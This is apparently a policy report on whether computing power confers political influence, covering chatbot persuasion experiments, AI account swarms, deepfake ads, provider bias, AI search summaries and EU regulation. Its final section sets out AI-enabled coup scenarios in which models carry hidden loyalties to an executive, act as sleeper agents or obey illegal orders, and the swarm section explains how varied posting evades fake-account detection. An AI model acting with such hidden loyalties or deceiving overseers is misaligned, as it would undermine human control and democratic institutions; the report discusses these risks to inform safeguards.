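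Wealth explains this pattern better than compute does. The two are connected, since Brockman and Amodei owe their fortunes to companies that could not exist without enormous numbers of chips. A cap on compute might therefore make future AI founders poorer and shrink their donations. But it would leave Musk, Bloomberg and the cryptocurrency industry as free to spend as before, and campaign finance rules would address all these donors more directly.

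Computing power could bring influence independently of wealth where officials depend on the machines themselves. Some planned data centres fall through for reasons unrelated to local politics, such as a shortage of grid connections. Researchers could compare how legislators vote on AI bills in districts where a data centre opened and in similar districts where one fell through. If legislators in the first group became friendlier to the industry than those in the second, and both groups received similar donations, the data centres would be a more likely cause than the donations.

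Another test would compare companies of similar value that hold very different amounts of computing power. If officials gave the larger holders more meetings, faster permits or gentler treatment for the same spending on lobbyists, wealth alone would not explain the difference. The most direct evidence would be a record of an official dropping a rule because a company threatened to withdraw its computing power or build elsewhere. Congressional investigators can demand such records, and the Democrats who take over the committees in January have promised to look into the White House's ties with the industry.

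## Can computing power sway elections?

A company or state with a lot of computing power could also try to change voters' minds directly, by having AI models argue with millions of them. It would need a persuasive model, enough chips to run it and voters willing to listen. A limit on how much computing power a company or state can hold would protect elections only if those under the limit would find it hard to get the model or the chips.

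### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited online. Participants rated political statements from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statements again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group that had no such conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written.

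Opinions of candidates seem harder to move than opinions of policies, at least in the United States. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises a study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters by 1.51. It also reports a shift of about ten points in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. Americans may have moved less because nearly all of them already had a firm opinion of Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific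 American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from ordinary campaign advertisements. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

Models can also be more persuasive than elite debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report on 18,978 conversations in which 6,923 people talked with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the model that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

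The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. With those limits, the models made about 12 factual claims in each conversation, compared with 37 without them. Participants could hardly tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones, and both persuaded them about equally well.

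A chatbot may be no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement, though. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 10,417 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot while others watched a video. The first experiment used a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for immigrants' access to college, and the second used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots did no better than the videos in either experiment. However, Chen and colleagues used older models and told them to build rapport and listen with compassion, as human canvassers do. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, such instructions worked worse than telling the model to be persuasive, so a chatbot that relied on facts might have beaten the advertisements.

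All the research teams also questioned participants again later:

| Experiment | Time until the later survey | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o only | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, as reported by Vargiu and Nai | 1 month | about a third |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

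In the 2026 study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before they vote or keep talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

### Do larger models persuade better?

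Models trained with more computing power are more persuasive, but not by much. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested models whose training compute differed by a factor of more than 10,000. They estimated that each tenfold increase in training compute made a model 1.59 points more persuasive, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13.

Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, could matter more than the amount of compute used in training. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o probably came from equally large training runs, but the later version was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute would have added only 3.19 points. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which both probably took several times as much compute to train.

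The researchers then post-trained some models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, which predicted how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. The persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. It then matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had taken roughly 50 times as much compute to train.

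Instructions also helped and required almost no extra resources. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

If a government capped training compute at a tenth of what the leading developers use, the best models would, by these estimates, lose about 1.6 points of persuasive effect. A campaign could recover more than that by telling the model to use facts, if it wasn't already doing so. The cap might have a somewhat larger effect, because the estimate covers only the first stage of training and developers also need compute for post-training. Newer models may also respond differently to scale. The 2026 experiments, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, found effects of around 13 points, but they used different topics and a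 different control group, so the increase cannot be attributed to compute.

### What a mass campaign would cost

Suppose a campaign wants to hold 10 million conversations, and the model writes 5,000 tokens in each. (A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) At $20 per million tokens, the total of 50 billion tokens would cost $1 million, or ten cents a conversation.

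The assumed length is generous. A model that wrote six replies, the usual number in the 2026 experiments, at 294 words each would produce about 1,800 words, or 2,400 tokens. The remaining tokens leave room for any reasoning the model does before it answers. The campaign would also pay for the model to read the conversation so far at every turn, but developers usually charge much less for reading than for writing.

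Using a model to try to sway an election would take very few chips. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so one with 100 billion parameters would need around 10²² FLOP for the whole campaign. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would need nearly 14,000 hours, so 20 of them could finish in a month. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if this estimate is a hundred times too low, 2,000 chips would be enough, and a cap low enough to prevent such a campaign would shut down many ordinary businesses.

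Voters' time costs far more than computing power. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, so it cost about £2.80. Ten million conversations at that rate would cost £28 million. A real campaign would probably buy advertisements or text messages that invite people to chat instead, and many people would ignore the invitation or leave after one reply.

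Chen and colleagues simulated chatbot persuasion with realistic costs for reaching voters and estimated that it would cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. Persuading 100,000 people would therefore cost $4.8–7.4 million instead of $10 million. Very little of that would pay for computation. In their first experiment, the chatbot raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, or one person in every eight, so at ten cents per conversation, the computation cost about 80 cents for each person persuaded. Cheaper or better chips could therefore hardly reduce the total. They add that campaigns can expand their advertising much more easily than they can find more people to talk to a chatbot.

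### Swarms of AI accounts

An operator could try to avoid this problem by reaching people on platforms they already use. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that pose as ordinary people on social media. Each account keeps the same identity over time, remembers past exchanges and writes in its own style, while the group works towards a shared goal. The accounts adjust to people's reactions and can operate on several platforms with little human supervision.

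A swarm would work mainly by making an opinion look popular. Its accounts would join different communities, learn how people there talk and introduce the same idea in each. They would like and repeat one another's posts until many unconnected people seemed to support the idea. Since people often take their peers' agreement as evidence, some would change their minds without hearing a better argument. Platforms used to catch fake accounts by looking for many that posted the same text at once, so a swarm that varied its words and timing would be harder to detect. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could also harass politicians and journalists until they withdrew from public life.

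They present these harms as possible, not as having already happened on a large scale. The best-studied older case is somewhat reassuring. During the 2016 US election, the Russian state-backed Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that slow, costly human labour limited the operation, and that AI could remove this limit. But cheaper labour wouldn't necessarily have widened its audience. AI would help more if it made the accounts interesting enough for real people to follow.

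Computing needs would not prevent a swarm of AI-run accounts either. If 10,000 accounts each wrote 100 posts of 100 tokens a day, the output would cost $2,000 a day at the same price of $20 per million tokens. Reading other people's posts would add to the cost, perhaps by a lot, but a government or a rich donor could afford it. Obtaining 10,000 accounts that platforms accept and people trust would be much harder.

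Schroeder and colleagues propose defences that focus on this weakness. Platforms would continuously look for accounts whose behaviour was too closely coordinated, outsiders would audit the results, and users could choose to hide suspicious posts. Attackers would adapt, so the aim is to make swarms expensive to run and easier to expose. Platforms may be reluctant, though, because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers.

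### AI in the elections of 2025 and 2026

So far, campaigns have mostly used AI to make advertisements. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) recounts how Andrew Cuomo posted and then deleted a fake video attacking Zohran Mamdani, the eventual winner, in the 2025 race for mayor of New York. In Utah the same year, the lieutenant governor warned voters about an AI-generated image of false results posted before the polls closed.

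CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, backed by more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. In one, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, seeming to speak to a camera in a video he never filmed, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Talarico won, as did Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, whom another advertisement depicted laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11".

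NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money spent on these ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that the ads were often too absurd to persuade anyone. But the defeats are weak evidence that the ads failed, because Democrats won by a landslide nationally and some of these candidates might have lost by more without them. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show the ads in some randomly chosen areas and not in others. Even a clear failure would reveal little about conversations with a chatbot, because the ads were one-way messages. Their sponsors also still had to pay to show them to voters, as they would for filmed ones.

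Foreign governments had the same difficulty finding an audience. CNA reports that the research firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from their own circles. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, apparently with little success, though some operations may still be undiscovered.

One Iranian operation used existing news outlets to reach an audience. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some outlets published them. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, and nobody has shown that it changed readers' opinions. The stories were published because editors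 trusted them, and writing 100 articles takes almost no compute.

Campaigns have reportedly also begun using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. No one can tell from the midterm results whether this worked, because so much else affected them.

### When the provider takes a side

A company whose assistant already has millions of users would not have to pay to reach them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by an American political consultants' foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. If 100 million people vote, one in five is 20 million, twice as many as in the example above, and they would start the conversations themselves. A provider that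 quietly favoured one candidate could reach a large share of them at almost no extra cost.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that if both sides in an election rely on the same few models, the companies that control those models could help one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Equal access for campaigns would not prevent this. A campaign that a provider turned away could switch to an open-weight model and train it to persuade, as the researchers did with Llama. Voters who ask their usual assistant about a candidate have less protection, since they may not realise that its answers favour one side.

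There are reasons to expect a smaller effect than in the experiments. An assistant that openly argued for one party would probably lose some of its influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. A hidden preference would avoid that reaction, but it would have to be subtle, so it would probably influence each person less. Only 1% of respondents in the consultants' survey called AI their most credible source of election information. The provider would also risk exposure by its employees or by researchers who compared the assistant's answers about different candidates.

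In a close race, a dominant AI provider looks more dangerous than an outside campaign using the same model. The campaign pays for every voter it reaches, competes with opponents who can use similar tools, and has to find its audience again for the next election. The provider keeps its audience, and a shift in votes too small for users to notice could still exceed the winning margin. But only a few companies have such reach, so regulators would know which ones to watch, whereas almost anyone could run a campaign with open-weight models.

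Compute matters more to the provider's power than to the outsider's, because serving hundreds of millions of people takes many chips. A share cap might reduce the danger if it divided those people among several independent assistants, so that no single company's bias reached most of them. But political questions probably make up only a small part of an assistant's work, so a provider that had to cut back could keep answering them and drop more demanding tasks, such as writing software. A cap could then leave the provider's political reach almost unchanged.

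## Does computing power give control over what the public reads?

Besides influencing elections, a company that runs a popular assistant decides whose reporting an answer draws on and how easily a reader can reach the original article. Other companies make similar decisions when they rank the posts in a feed, choose which assistant comes with a phone or agree to host a website. Google, Amazon and Meta all do some of these things and also own millions of AI chips, so people can easily mistake power that comes from elsewhere for power that comes from the chips. A simple test is whether a newcomer with just as many chips but no users could do the same.

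### Feeds

More people now get news from social media and video networks (54%) than from television (52%) or news organisations' own sites and apps (51%). These figures come from a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets by the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, and are reported in The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

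A recommender system predicts how likely a person is to watch, like or share each post that might appear in their feed. The company gives each prediction a weight, and the posts with the highest totals go to the top.

Third-party estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that in mid-2025 this work used about half of Meta's AI chips and frontier AI used the rest. The split is uncertain, and Meta has probably moved chips to frontier AI since. But Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting chips not yet installed, and even a third of that would be more than SpaceXAI was using in total.

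Meta credits better recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook over a year, and much of a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. But deciding what to promote takes almost no computing power, even when the decision affects a huge audience. In February 2024, Meta stopped recommending political posts on Instagram and Threads from accounts a user didn't follow, and in January 2025 it started again.

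TikTok's feed shows how much the weights in a feed's algorithm matter. In November 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that the feed can draw users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that the Commission believes the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their requests to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok could stop using viewing time as a signal. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". The case concerns mental health, but a feed that overrides someone's wish to see fewer diet videos could also override a wish to see fewer videos about a politician.

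A new company with as many chips as Meta could train an equally large recommender system, but it would have no users and no record of what people like to watch. Most of a feed's influence therefore comes from its users. A cap on chips might make Meta's feed slightly less absorbing, but Meta could still promote or demote any subject it chose.

### Answers in place of links

Google often shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results. The search engine finds relevant pages and gives them to a model to base the summary on, a step known as grounding. Google decides which pages to use and how visibly to credit them. A reader who is satisfied with the summary has no reason to visit the publisher, which depends on visits to sell advertising and subscriptions.

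In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because Google tends to summarise simple questions that might not have led to a click anyway. It also covers all kinds of searches, not just those for news, and Google often shows a row of news articles instead of a summary when people search for breaking news. But according to Fortune (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that news publishers had lost traffic since Google's AI summaries appeared.

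The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents got news from a separate chatbot such as ChatGPT every week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Among the youngest respondents, 17% used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. These figures leave out people who only read AI summaries in a search engine, so they understate how many people get news from AI.

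In the same survey, only 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through to the original source from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search. Most of that gap exists because few people use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents in those markets did, which means nearly half of chatbot users claimed to click through regularly. People may overestimate how often they click through, and Pew's tracking data suggest caution about such claims. A third of chatbot users also ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, which gives its developer some influence over publishers' reputations as well as their traffic.

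AI chatbots often answer news questions incorrectly. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in a project led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or incorrect in 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Newer models may do better, and public broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with these services for readers.

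Answering questions about the news would take a small part of a leading developer's computing power. OpenAI counts 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the European Union, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. If each of them read ten 500-token news answers every day, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP a day to write them, or roughly 9,300 H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed. If the model also read 5,000 tokens of web pages before each answer, the total would be about 100,000 chips, or 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Few people ask for nearly that much news, so here too a cap would have to be very tight to matter.

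### What Google could demand of publishers

Google's power over publishers comes from its audience. News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026) reports that more than 90% of UK searches take place on Google. A newspaper can therefore hardly stop Google from collecting its pages. Google also used those pages in its AI products, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that publishers had too little choice about this. A company with as many chips but no search engine could not have put publishers in that position.

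The CMA imposed new rules on Google in June 2026, using its powers over companies it has designated as having "strategic market status". The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) lets publishers refuse to let Google use content collected for search to train its models or ground their answers. Google may not rank publishers lower in its ordinary search results for refusing. It must also credit sources clearly in AI answers and give publishers data on how users engage with their content there. Google's designation does not cover its Gemini assistant, but the requirement still applies if Gemini uses pages that Google collected for search.

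Google doesn't have to pay for the publishers' content it uses, though. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*, a law firm's analysis, describes this as a serious limit and notes complaints that publishers cannot opt out of each AI feature separately. A newspaper that opts out alone may lose its place in the answer to a competitor that stays in. The new right to opt out will therefore be most useful to publishers that have exclusive reporting or can negotiate together. Publishers can at least sue Google themselves if it breaks the rules.

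A second requirement, also imposed in June, makes Google rank unpaid results, including in AI answers, by objective criteria that don't discriminate between businesses. The European Commission has been investigating since December 2025 whether Google uses publishers' content for AI on unfair terms.

### The default assistant

Most people keep the default settings on their phone or browser, so the company that controls those settings can send their questions to the assistant it prefers. Apple chose Google's Gemini to run behind the revamped Siri, though Apple is not among the five largest owners of AI chips. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, cited that deal in comments to the CMA and argued that the regulator's first proposals would do little to open up the channels through which people reach search services.

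People in the UK can already choose a search engine on Android phones and in Google's Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *UK competition watchdog wants to give Android and Chrome users more search*. In September 2026 the competition regulator, the CMA, proposed that Google should offer the choice again every year and include AI assistants that meet certain requirements. As of early November the CMA had not made a final decision, but it expected to do so by the end of the year. Apple has reportedly prepared its software so that other companies' models, such as Claude, can replace the one behind Siri.

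Whoever controls the device or the browser sets the default. Computing power matters indirectly, because only a few companies could have supplied Apple with a strong enough model. A choice screen lets users pick the default themselves, but it does not increase the number of suppliers.

### Hidden instructions

Developers usually start every conversation with a system prompt, a block of text that the model treats as instructions and that users normally cannot see. An employee with access can change the prompt in minutes, and the change affects everyone who uses the assistant.

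In February 2025, users of Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, found that it had been instructed to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. The company said someone had changed Grok's prompt without permission, and it started to publish the assistant's prompts.

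Neither change required extra chips, and xAI had the least compute of the five leading developers. It could influence people because it controlled the prompt and had X's users as an audience. Both changes were crude enough for users to notice. A slight preference for some sources over others would be much harder to detect, and if a developer created it through training, publishing the prompt would not reveal it.

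Many people already think that chatbots lean politically to one side. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. For 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral, so even a short instruction can change how slanted the answers seem. But the study measured how answers appear to readers, and an accurate answer can seem biased to someone who dislikes it. The results also don't show whether any company intended the slant, which may come from the text a model learned from or from the people who rated its answers during training.

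### Refusal to host

On 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon's cloud division suspended Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Amazon said Parler had broken its contract by failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Apple and Google also removed Parler's app from their stores. Parler sued Amazon, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. The network stayed offline for about a month until it found another host.

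Amazon's power over Parler came from owning ordinary web servers, not AI chips, and from a contract that allowed it to suspend a customer. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls such decisions "private governance" and sees the greatest risk to people's rights when they need a service but cannot easily replace the provider, see how it makes decisions or challenge those decisions effectively. Parler could at least go to court and find another host.

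An AI developer might find it much harder to switch cloud providers. It may need hundreds of thousands of chips when other customers have already reserved most new capacity. If two or three of the five hyperscalers refused to serve a developer because of its assistant's answers, the developer might not find enough chips elsewhere for a year or more. Refusing would cost a cloud company a great deal of revenue, but some cloud companies also compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while promoting Gemini.

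No cloud company is publicly known to have cut off a developer to control what the public reads, but even a new company with many chips and no users would have the power to do so. Capping the share of computing power one company can own could help by giving developers more providers to choose from. Governments could also address the danger directly by requiring large cloud companies to give customers notice and reasons before cutting them off, and a right to appeal.

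### What EU law covers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, bases its strictest duties on the number of users, starting at 45 million a month in the EU. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot subject to these duties when the European Commission classed it as a very large search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and public security. It must also hire an outside auditor every year and give approved researchers access to data.

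Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI should also examine how its choice of sources affects publishers, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) specifically names media pluralism. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites. It is less clear how far the DSA's duties apply when ChatGPT answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess.

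The Commission has been slow to use these powers. By December 2026 it had made 20 preliminary findings but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Two, Temu and AliExpress, are online shops. The third, X, paid €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission began investigating Meta in April 2024, and the part about the visibility of political content was still going on at the end of November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

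In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make at least 23,000 sexual images of children, and the European Commission is investigating. This is an easier case for regulators than a slanted answer about a politician, which would be harder to prove and easier to defend, but it has still tested the EU's enforcement system. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks what regulators could achieve against more contested content if they cannot enforce the law here.

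The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, protects news organisations from large platforms. A platform that wants to remove or restrict a recognised news organisation's content under its own rules must usually explain why and allow 24 hours for a reply. This duty does not apply to search engines, so it does not cover ChatGPT, which is currently classified as one. The Act also does not require an AI assistant to cite any particular newspaper. From May 2027 it will give people a right to change the default settings that control access to television and audio services, but the right does not cover written news.

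### Do rival assistants solve the problem?

Someone who distrusts ChatGPT can ask Claude, Gemini or Grok, or download an open-weight model and write its instructions themselves. Researchers can ask ten assistants the same question and publish the differences. Most people also get news elsewhere, since only 1% rely mainly on AI for it. The owner of a town's only newspaper arguably had more control over local information than any AI developer has today.

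Competition protects readers less when one company controls how they reach an answer, as Google does in search. An open-weight model doesn't help someone who never leaves the results page. The study of 24 models also suggests that different assistants may make similar mistakes or share a slant. Marciniak warns that models that appear to compete may depend on the same cloud provider, so a dispute with that provider could affect several of them.

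An open-weight model also needs up-to-date material to answer questions about the news. Google has spent decades collecting web pages and recording which results people choose. According to Search Engine Journal, the European Commission decided in July 2026, under the EU's Digital Markets Act, to let some chatbots with search functions obtain search data from Google. That data may be more useful than additional chips to a small rival that wants to answer news questions.

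### The free-speech objection

A rule that required balanced answers would make an official decide what counts as balanced. The official might favour the government, and even an honest one would have to rule on questions that voters still dispute. American courts have long been hostile to such rules. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority said that platforms also express themselves when they select posts according to their own content rules. The court did not decide how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer is anyone's speech.

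Vague duties could also leave people less informed. A company that risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue might find it safer to refuse all political questions. Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections in 2024, though no law required it to.

This objection is much weaker against rules that don't regulate the content of answers. A newspaper can withdraw its articles from AI Overviews, or a user can pick a different assistant from a menu, without any official judging what the assistant may say. The DSA's duty to reduce risks to elections is harder to defend against this objection, because the Commission must judge whether a company has done enough, which it can hardly do without forming a view of the answers.

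## Does concentration make catastrophe more or less likely?

Influence over voters and readers has so far depended more on money and audiences than on chips. Chips could matter more if AI systems learned to do the work of soldiers, engineers and officials, because whoever held the chips could then get that work done without having to persuade people. Some researchers fear that a small group would use such systems to seize a country. Others worry more about terrorists with powerful open-weight models, or about AI systems that nobody can control. Spreading compute among more owners might make a takeover harder but an attack or an accident more likely.

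### How an AI-enabled coup would work

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. AI can't yet do all of this, but they note that many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years.

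Today a coup needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep working. In established democracies most of them would refuse to help, and would expect their colleagues to refuse too, which is one reason coups there are rare. Robots would refuse only if someone had designed them to. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival rushes to replace its soldiers with robots that must obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so some of the robots carry out an illegal order. The head of state might not need many of them, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening.

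Employees restrain a company's leaders in much the same way. Greg Brockman withdrew his second political donation after employees protested. An executive who had replaced his staff with obedient AI systems would not have faced those protests.

Someone outside the military chain of command could instead build AI with a hidden loyalty. The chief executive of a leading developer would be best placed to do it. He would replace his researchers with AI systems that obeyed him, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty to its successors, until the army bought weapons that one of them had designed or controlled. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. So far this deception is basic and easy to discover, and an executive would struggle to slip a hidden loyalty into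 a well-known model without colleagues noticing. Detection methods will improve, but outside auditors could still miss it if the developer's AI was much better than theirs.

A person with exclusive access to the strongest AI might not need an automated army. He could have his AI systems design weapons and run the factories that made them, with no human workers to raise the alarm. He could also use the systems as political strategists, to win elections by large margins and find legal ways to remove the checks on his power. If the army did use robots, he could try to hack them. Forethought expects access to narrow because fewer developers will be able to afford the most advanced models, and because each developer will keep its most dangerous capabilities from the public and most of its own staff. Senior executives and officials could demand an exemption from these restrictions.

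These mechanisms would reinforce one another. Exclusive access to the best AI researchers makes it easier to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, and a secretly loyal model could do its best work only for whoever it serves.

The evidence for all this is mostly reasoning and invented scenarios. A laboratory demonstration that models can hide a goal doesn't show that a secretly loyal army would pass inspection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a wider study of AI catastrophes, makes the same point that each step in a scenario needs its own argument, and support for one step doesn't automatically carry over to the rest.

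### What compute adds

The number of AI workers that can run at once depends directly on compute. Under the election example's assumptions, an H100 running a 100-billion-parameter model at a tenth of the chip's peak speed could write about 1,000 tokens a second, enough for 20 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips could have run some 35 million of these agents if they had done nothing else. Each agent would have worked around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person works. Forethought suggests that in 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies, assuming that each was as efficient as a human brain.

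A system able to replace a weapons engineer might need a larger model and many more tokens, so the real number could be far smaller, though it would still be proportional to the number of chips. Taking away 90% of OpenAI's compute would leave 3.5 million agents in this example, which might be enough to plan a coup. The leader's chance of success would depend less on that total than on how many equally capable agents the government and rival companies could use to detect and resist him.

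A lead in compute can also widen a lead in capability. A developer with more chips can run more experiments. Once AI can do AI research, it can also run more automated researchers. Forethought adds that a leader might extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them. Inside the company, executives could assign extra compute to their own projects.

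Giving outsiders the same model would not fully correct the imbalance, because the best results may take more inference compute than they have. A parliamentary committee running the model on a hundred chips could do far less with it than an executive running it on a million. This is probably the clearest case of compute itself giving its holder power.

No developer seems to have a decisive lead in compute. OpenAI used about as much as Google DeepMind and less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, according to estimates for the end of 2025. The five leading developers could double their combined share of the world's compute without any of them gaining a lead over the others. The risk of a coup therefore depends more on the gap between the leader and its nearest rival than on the group's combined share.

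### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought recommends that developers train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty in an AI model. Independent auditors with access to each model's internal workings and training data would search for such loyalties. Security measures would apply to the chief executive as well as junior staff. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person could control enough of it to stage a coup. Developers would also share their strongest capabilities with a wider group, such as auditors and legislators from all the main parties.

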